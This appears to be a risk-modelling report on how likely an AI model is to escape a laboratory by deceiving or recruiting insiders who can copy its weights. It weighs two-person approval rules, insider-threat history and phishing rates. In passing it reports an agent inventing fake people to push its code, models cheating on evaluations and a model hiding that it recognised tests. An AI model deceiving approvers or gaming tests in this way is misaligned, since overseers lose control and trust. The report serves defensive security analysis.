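The last two rules require the same number of signatures, but the risk under one is about 44 times the risk under the other. Adding signatures makes up for a careless approver only slowly. If the first approver lets half through, adding a second who independently does the same lowers the risk only from 22% to 12%. It would take seven such approvers to match one who lets through 1%.

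The approver's probability of agreeing, q, is probably much higher than the requester's, p. The AI has to persuade the requester itself, whereas the approver is asked by a colleague they know, who sincerely believes the request is necessary. Nearly all such requests are legitimate, which also encourages routine approval. A rate from phishing tests is therefore a poor estimate of q.

When requesters can choose their approver, the number of people with access matters again. If a deceived requester can ask the other 49 people in turn until someone agrees, and each is fooled 1% of the time, the chance of finding an approver is 1 − 0.99^49, or 39%. The overall risk rises from 0.5% to 18%. This is about twice the risk under the any-two rule, because each pair gets two chances, one with each person as the requester. If everyone knows a colleague who approves anything, the risk is almost back to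 39.5%.

Shortening the access list also reduces the risk by a larger proportion when two people must agree, because 50 people form 1,225 pairs and 25 people form only 300. Halving the list cuts the risk from 8.9% to 2.6% if two people are needed, and from 39.5% to 22% if one is enough.

### How much a second check catches

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on q, because many require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses skipped or left unfinished only 6.5% of the checks. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

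When the rules required a second check, the odds of an error were 11% lower if nurses did the check than if they skipped it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had no benefit. When nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds were 29% lower. Those nurses may have paid more attention to checks they thought worthwhile, or they may have been more careful in general. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well they work.

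*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the second nurse accounts for the whole difference, about 71% of errors still got through. An approver who let through the same share (q = 71%) would leave the group of 50 with a risk of 30%, not far below the 39.5% with no approver.

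The wider evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, rated three as good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should continue to use independent checks judiciously. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent, so the review doesn't contradict this advice.

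Many of the reasons checks fail in hospitals would also apply in a laboratory. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, having no free colleague and the belief that a check is unnecessary. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior nurse. Even when people do check, they may skip most of the steps. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

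Laboratory experiments suggest that a second inspector spends less time searching when they can see the first inspector's results. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find rare targets hidden in images that resembled mammograms. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who inspected the same images without seeing each other's results found 71% between them, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors. In a second experiment, the second inspector could see what the first had marked and spent significantly less time searching, but pairs still did better than individuals.

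Pairs have no such advantage in some other tasks. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports that people who shared the job of watching an automated system each found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and that together they did no better than one person. The problem disappeared when they expected feedback on their individual performance.

The checkers in these studies were all looking for accidental errors, such as a nurse's slip. An AI could design its request to get past a checker, so q may be higher for an AI than these studies suggest.

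### Two people who fail together

Joint approval gives much less protection if the same pressure or lie can work on both people. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. It took two managers to open the vault, so the thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the two to cooperate, and took £26 million.

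Insiders also conspire. In one database of crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies made up about 10% of cases. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Requiring two people to approve an action can lose much of its benefit if even a small share of helpers recruit a colleague. If each of 20 people would knowingly help an AI at the middle rate of 750 per million a year, the yearly chance of at least one helper is 1.5%, and the chance of two independent helpers is about 0.01%. If one helper in ten recruited a colleague, the chance of two helpers would be about 0.15%, or 14 times as high. The share who recruit could be higher than one in ten, because a rule that requires two people gives a would-be helper a reason to find a partner.

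A lure that deceives the requester can also deceive the approver, who may rely on the same false explanation. Suppose this happens with one bad request in five, and the approver is otherwise fooled 1% of the time. Then q is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%, and the risk with 50 requesters rises from 0.5% to 9.9%. Adding a second approver who relies on the same explanation lowers the risk only to 9.5%.

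### Warning signs that nobody acts on

A second person also has to act on what they notice. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a military base in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors, but every formal evaluation he received was positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army needed psychiatrists, and Hasan's superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base.

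Two offices of an FBI-led terrorism task force also knew that Hasan had been emailing a foreign terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was. Two approvers can fail in the same way if each assumes the other has read a request.

Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect. In 2012 three protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors, but the guards had apparently grown tired of checking alarms because a new system was producing ten times as many false ones as the old system. An approver who receives a warning with every request may also learn to ignore the warnings.

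Warning signs look more useful in hindsight than they are. In a study cited by Bunn and Sagan, 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried a supervisor or colleague. But the study covered only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many other employees did too. If one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur, and 5% of the others also behave in worrying ways, only about one worrying employee in 500 is a saboteur. Those odds are too low to justify dismissing people, but they may justify taking longer over a request for the weights.

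Vetting people when they join doesn't remove the need to watch for warning signs later. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, political scientist Scott Sagan compares background checks to snapshots, because people change afterwards.

### Whether more guards can mean less security

Sagan had earlier argued that extra people do not always add protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire in three ways.

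The first problem with adding guards is that any new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, and one such insider might be enough to defeat all the rest. Sagan compares this to adding engines to an aircraft, which also raises the chance that one catches fire and destroys the plane. The second is shirking, when guards put in less effort because they expect others to do the job. The third is overconfidence, when extra protection makes an organisation feel safe enough to take more risks.

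The risk from insiders depends on which people, or combinations of people, can act. Adding a person who can act alone gives the AI another way out, while adding a person whose approval is also required does not, because a corrupt approver can let a bad request through but can't carry it out alone. If any two people on a list can act together, each new person can form a pair with everyone already on it.

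Shirking can affect any form of joint approval, and it can cancel the benefit completely. Suppose requesters trust the approver to catch mistakes and become less careful, which doubles their chance of being deceived from 1% to 2%. If the approver also trusts the requesters and lets half of the bad requests through, the chance that any one requester is deceived and the request is approved is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. This is the same chance as before the laboratory added an approver, so the risk is again 39.5%.

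How much harm shirking does depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that in Sagan's example a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn instead assumes that each added guard lowers effectiveness by a fixed proportion of its current level, such as 15% or 5%. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack under each assumption.

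| Guards | Each added guard costs the others 15 points | Each costs 15% of the current level | Each costs 5% of the current level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | almost 100% |

All three versions improve with a second guard, but none improves much with more than four. If approvers behave like these guards, it is worth requiring a second signature but probably not a fifth.

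Bunn adds that larger guard forces can make insiders less dangerous. A site with few guards may not have enough people for a two-person rule, let alone the three-person rule that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use. One traitor among 20 guards also does less harm than one among five. Bunn notes that Sagan cautioned against assuming that more guards are always better, but never recommended against adding them.

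*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Insiders reduced security, and shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence alone didn't cause a failure. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the ability to supervise guards didn't grow with their number, which makes a larger force easier to infiltrate. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it can't show how often real security forces fail this way.

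Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies. Yellman thinks Sagan overstates the dangers of redundancy. Apostolakis doubts that extra guards are redundant in the engineering sense, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. That objection applies less to approvers, because any one of them can stop a request by refusing it.

### Making the second opinion independent

An approver is independent of a requester if the approver is no more likely to be fooled when the requester has been. A laboratory can make approvers more independent by choosing them from another team, with a different manager and no stake in the requester's deadline. It should assign approvers rather than let requesters choose them, and prevent anyone from taking a refused request to somebody else.

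The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the requester or the AI. Phoning the requester on a known number can expose an impostor who has stolen an account, but it doesn't help if a genuine requester has been deceived, because they will sincerely confirm the request. The approver has to examine the code or data directly instead of relying on a summary from either of them.

Using AI reviewers makes it harder to ensure that reviews are independent. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If the model trying to escape is the reviewer, or can influence the reviewer, the review isn't independent.

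Approvers might approve fewer requests automatically if they had to write down what the act will do and why someone might need it before reading the requester's explanation. They would refuse the request if they couldn't do this. Cymek's results suggest that forming a view first would help, though the experiments didn't involve access requests.

Laboratories can measure q by sending approvers fake requests that they should refuse. If an approver refuses 59 in a row, q is probably below 5% (with 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299. The tests may also keep approvers alert. Cymek notes that people often miss things they rarely see, and that airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans for this reason. Telling each approver how they did would provide the individual feedback that helped people in the monitoring experiment.

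Such tests are useful only if approvers don't know when to expect them. Bunn and Sagan describe how the contractor guarding Y-12 told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor received $2.2 million in bonuses.

A refusal should also trigger an investigation. If the first refusal ends the AI's attempt, the risk can't exceed q, however many people can make requests. With 200 requesters, a p of 1% and an approver who lets half through, the risk is 63% if the AI can keep trying and 43% if the first refusal stops it. If the approver lets through only 1%, stopping the AI at the first refusal limits the risk to 1%.

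### What AI developers require

At least two leading developers say they use joint approval to protect weights. Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also required extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and could be bypassed in some ways, and said it was working to reduce both.

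OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among the access controls for unreleased weights, alongside encryption, monitoring and detailed logs.

Other developers may have similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of 12 published policies covered the security of weights. The exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. But a policy can cover weight security without requiring two people to agree, so this count doesn't show how common joint approval is.

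A published rule also omits most of the information needed to estimate the risk. Anthropic's description of its system doesn't specify who may act as the second person or how often they refuse. Independent auditors could test this, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Without a measured q, the risk under a two-person rule could be near 0.5% or near 22% for the same 50 people.

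### Whether a group is harder to persuade than one person

Whether several people are harder for an AI to persuade than one depends on how many of them have to agree. The table uses the low, middle and high rates for an AI in a live conversation and assumes that people decide independently.

| Chance of persuading each person | Any one of three is enough | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
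| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 45% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 39% | 77% | 34% | 6% |
| 63% | 95% | 69% | 25% |

At the high rate, an AI is more likely to win over at least two people out of three (69%) than to win over one particular person (63%). Whenever each person is more likely than not to give in, a majority vote makes the AI's task easier. Requiring all three to agree always makes it harder if they decide independently.

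But people in a group influence each other. An AI could start with the person most likely to agree and let that person persuade the others, who may trust a colleague more than a machine. Suppose the first person has a 39% chance of agreeing, the second has a 60% chance if the first agrees, and the third has an 80% chance if both do. The chance that all three agree is then 19%. This is about three times the 6% chance for independent decisions, but about half the chance of persuading the first person alone.

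Requiring everyone's agreement also protects against a poor choice of members. A laboratory with a single gatekeeper could pick its most careful employee, while a panel of three would probably include someone less careful. If all three must agree, the most careful member can still block a request, so the others can't raise the risk unless they pressure that member or make them less attentive.

No direct evidence shows how large the benefit is, because the AI-box games had one gatekeeper each and the persuasion experiments mostly measured people one at a time. Members of a group can notice when a colleague starts arguing for the AI and replace them, but only if they can talk without the AI taking part and know that the other members are real. The agent in the AI Security Institute incident invented several people to press for its code, and they could have passed as approvers under a rule that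 counted accounts instead of verified people.

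## A worked estimate for one laboratory

This section works through a complete estimate for the imaginary laboratory with 20 people on its official list and 200 who could get the weights copied. Suppose that anyone who controls one of those 200 people's logins can copy the weights, and that the laboratory has no phishing-resistant keys. The enabling act is then giving up a login. The laboratory is considering cutting the 200 to 20, and possibly adding a fixed approver who must agree to every copy.

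### The inputs

Each input is labelled measured, adjusted or assumed. A measured value comes from counting what people did in other workplaces. An adjusted value is based on such a count but changed to fit this case. An assumed value is not based on a count.

| Input | Value | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who can act alone | 200, or 20 after a cut | Assumed |
| Chance that one message obtains a login (p) | 2% | Measured |
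| AI multiplier on the odds of deception | 3 | Adjusted |
| Differences between lures | In proportion to the ten at UC San Diego Health | Adjusted |
| Chance that the approver passes a bad request (q) | 2% or 50% | Assumed |
| Knowing help, low rate | One in a million per person-year | Measured |
| Knowing help, high rate | One in ten thousand per person-year | Adjusted |
| AI multiplier for knowing help | 10 | Assumed |
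| Chance that the AI tries | 1% to 100% | Assumed |

Only two of the nine rows are measurements, which is normal for this kind of work. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) modeled the Hugging Face break-in by multiplying the chances of five stages, from an agent's first shortcut to a failure of detection. They call every parameter an assumption and say their percentages are meaningful only within the model. The same limit applies to the figures here, which are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting what will happen under any of them.

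### One campaign of deception

Suppose an AI sends one message to each person who can act, and each person has a 2% chance of giving up a login. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%. With 20 people, it is 33%. If a fixed approver must also be fooled, and this happens independently 2% of the time, each message has a 0.02 × 0.02 chance of leading to an escape, and the risk with 20 people is 0.8%. If the approver instead passes half of all bad requests, the risk is 18%.

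The table shows these cases recalculated with the AI multiplier, which raises p from 2% to 5.8%, and with a common cause. Where one person is enough, the common cause is a single lure that the AI picks at random and sends to everyone. Where an approver must agree, it is a false explanation that fools both the requester and the approver in one out of five bad requests.

| Arrangement | Basic formula | AI multiplier | Common cause | Both |
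| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 people, any one can act | 98% | almost 100% | 86% | 96% |
| 20 people, any one can act | 33% | 70% | 30% | 59% |
| 20 people and an approver fooled 2% of the time | 0.8% | 6% | 8% | 25% |
| 20 people and an approver who passes half | 18% | 44% | 21% | 51% |

In the third row, the multiplier also applies to the approver's odds. That arrangement has the lowest risk in every column but depends most on the assumptions. The two corrections together make its risk about 30 times as high but hardly change the result for 200 people.

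Other studies would give different multipliers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Those odds are 1.8 to 2.9 times as high, which would put the risk at 51% to 68% when 20 people can each act alone. The click rates that Heiding and colleagues found for AI-written and generic emails imply a multiplier of almost 9 and a risk of 96%. The first result concerns opinions and the second comes from about 50 people, so neither is a good reason to abandon the multiplier of 3.

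Test phishing emails from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, provide a rough outside check on the formula. CISA sends them to organisations that ask for an assessment. One email in ten fooled a recipient, and eight organisations in ten had at least one victim. With p at 10%, the formula predicts that 80% of organisations would have a victim if each received about 15 emails. CISA's summary doesn't give the number of emails. If each organisation received 100, the formula would predict a victim in almost every organisation, and the two in ten without one would suggest that rates differ between organisations or that people in the same organisation tend to fail together.

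None of these figures allows for a response by the security team. CISA reports that 84% of employees took the bait within ten minutes. This must mean 84% of those who took it at all, since so few emails worked. If the imaginary laboratory blocked the attack ten minutes after sending, each person would still have a 1.7% chance of giving up a login before then. The risk would fall only from 98% to 97% with 200 people, and from 33% to 29% with 20.

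### Five years of knowing help

Over five years, 200 people accumulate 1,000 person-years of access, and 20 people accumulate 100. The low rate assumed for people knowingly helping an AI escape is roughly the rate of known espionage among Americans with security clearances. The high rate is slightly above the working estimate of 75 per million.

| Rate per person-year | 200 people | 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
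| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in a million, with the AI multiplier | 1% | 0.1% |
| One in ten thousand | 9.5% | 1% |
| One in ten thousand, with the AI multiplier | 63% | 9.5% |
| The same, with all the help in one year out of ten | 36% | 8.8% |

The rows with the multiplier assume that an AI looks for helpers throughout the five years. The last row has the same long-run average but assumes that people help only in bad years, such as during a scandal, and that these years occur at random.

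The 1% estimate for 20 people covers five years, while the 0.8% estimate for deception with a careful approver covers one campaign. If the AI ran a campaign every month for five years and nobody became warier, the 0.8% would grow to 38%.

### Which input moves the answer most

Ozer and colleagues tested their model 300 times, each time changing every coefficient at random by up to 25%. Strong controls at every stage gave the lowest risk each time, so their ranking doesn't depend on getting the coefficients exactly right. A 25% variation is too small for the imaginary laboratory because it would move p only between 1.5% and 2.5%, whereas the phishing evidence is consistent with anything from 0.4% to 10%.

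The next table therefore varies one input at a time across its plausible range and keeps the others at their basic values. The upper limit for q is the share of errors that may have got past a second nurse in the older hospital comparison.

| Input | Range | 200 people, any one can act | 20 people and a careful approver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p for a generic message | 0.4% to 10% | 55% to almost 100% | 0.2% to 3.9% |
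| AI multiplier on p | 1 to 7 | 98% to almost 100% | 0.8% to 4.9% |
| Headcount | 20 to 200 | 33% to 98% | 0.8% to 7.7% |
| Approver's error rate (q) | 1% to 71% | no approver | 0.4% to 25% |
| Chance that the AI tries | 1% to 100% | 1% to 98% | 0.008% to 0.8% |

The chance that the AI tries affects the estimate most in both columns, but mainly because so little is known about it that its range has to be wide. Among the inputs the laboratory can control, headcount matters most when anyone can act alone, and the approver's error rate matters most when an approver is required. A laboratory that has just appointed an approver would learn more by testing that person than by running another phishing simulation.

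For knowing help, the rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Its low and high values differ by a factor of 100 before any multiplier, while cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces the risk by a factor of about ten.

How skilfully the AI persuades may matter less than how many people it reaches. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, and the gain in signatures ranged only from 16 to 24 percentage points. They suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), however, splits the risk from criminals who use AI into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and finds that all four contributed across its nine scenarios. The estimate here leaves out damage because it gives only the chance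 of an escape.

### Multiplying by the chance that the AI tries

Multiplying the figures for deception by the chance that the AI tries gives the full risk for one campaign.

| Chance that the AI tries | 200 people | 20 people | 20 people and a careful approver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.008% |

A laboratory with 200 people and a model that tries to escape 1% of the time has an estimated risk of about 1%. The estimate is similar, at 0.8%, for a laboratory with 20 people, a careful approver and a model that always tries. If the first model's true chance of trying is 50%, the first laboratory's risk is 49%. The second estimate already assumes that the model always tries, so an error in that assumption can't raise the risk above 0.8%.

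A low chance of an attempt per task also adds up. If a model works through 1,000 separate tasks and has a 0.1% chance of attempting an escape in each, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. With 200 people, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the chance of an escape is also about 63%. With 20 people and the careful approver, the chance is 0.8%.

The evidence for any low value is weak. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour in its July incident is in other settings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cybersecurity tasks. Cheating on a task differs from deceiving a person, but the study shows how hard it is to measure a model's inclinations. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. When asked, models that had cheated described this as wrong less than half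 the time. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Counting attempts in tests may therefore give too low a figure.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers argue separately about a model's means, motive and opportunity, so that the case for safety doesn't fail when new evidence undermines one of them. A low chance that the model will try to escape is an argument about motive, while access rules concern opportunity. The guide also expects motive to become the most important in the long run, because very capable models in wide use may have both the means and the opportunity. Good access rules therefore don't justify neglecting a model's inclinations. But a laboratory can replace a model in a day with one that may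 be more inclined to try, and it would need longer than that to cut an access list from 200 people to 20.

### How a laboratory could measure its own p

For unknowing help, the laboratory can estimate p itself instead of using figures from hospitals and universities. It can run authorised tests on the people who count toward n, including contractors if their employers agree. The tests should record whether people enter a login on a test page, the harmless equivalent of the enabling act, and not just whether they click a link.

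UC San Diego Health's experiment is a good model for the permissions. According to Ho and colleagues, the hospital's security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work, and the outside researchers saw only anonymised data. The hospital also assured staff that the results would not affect their employment. This assurance matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because people who fear punishment may hide mistakes the laboratory needs to know about.

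The company that Tóth and colleagues studied sent its first test before any compulsory training, to get a baseline. It never sent anyone the same template twice and targeted each person at most ten times in a year. A laboratory should also assign several lures at random. NIST recommends rating an email's difficulty separately for each type of job, because a message that fits a manager's work may be irrelevant to someone in the legal department.

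Counting messages that nobody could have seen will make the estimate of p too low, so Ho and colleagues removed inactive accounts. The laboratory should also record when each report arrives and how long the security team takes to act on it, so that one test can be used to estimate both p and the response time.

A small laboratory can't get a precise answer from one round. If four of 200 people give up a login, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. With 20 people who can each act alone, the risk that at least one gives up a login is then between 10% and 64%. The laboratory also couldn't compare two kinds of training, because Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

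### When nobody fails

Suppose the laboratory tests 100 people and none of them gives up a login. The true rate may still be well above zero. The chance that m people all pass is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m

For 100 people, that is about 3%. If 200 people can each act alone and each has a 3% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 99.8%, so the perfect score is not reassuring. Even with 20 people, the chance could be 46%.

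To show that the risk is below 10%, the laboratory would need about 5,700 tests without a failure if 200 people have access and about 570 if 20 do, or roughly 28 per person in either case. Testing the same people 28 times isn't as good as testing new ones, because they learn to recognise the tests. With 20 people instead of 200, the laboratory has less risk and a better chance of showing that the risk is below 10%.

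Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Those questions apply to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody has published how many people had access or how many thefts would have come to light, so we can't use this zero to calculate an upper limit on the rate.

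### Checking someone else's estimate

An estimate of 98.24% for the imaginary laboratory would be misleading, even though the arithmetic is correct. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that false precision is worse than acknowledged uncertainty, and asks developers to include the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions. It also recommends putting the details of insider protections in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious insider could exploit them. A developer may therefore have good reason to leave some answers to these questions out of a public summary, but a regulator or auditor should be able to get them.

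- Which act does the estimate cover? "Escape" is too vague.
- Is each rate per attempt, per campaign or per year?
- Does the headcount include administrators, help-desk staff, contractors and former employees who could get the power to act? If it matches the official access list exactly, it is probably too low.
- Where does p come from? A useful source gives the number of people tested and what they did, and separates those who refused from those who never saw the message. Any change to allow for an AI should be visible as a separate step.
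- Could several people fail for the same reason? An estimate that treats a requester and an approver as independent should give evidence for it.
- How long does the laboratory take to respond, and did someone time it in a drill or copy it from a policy?
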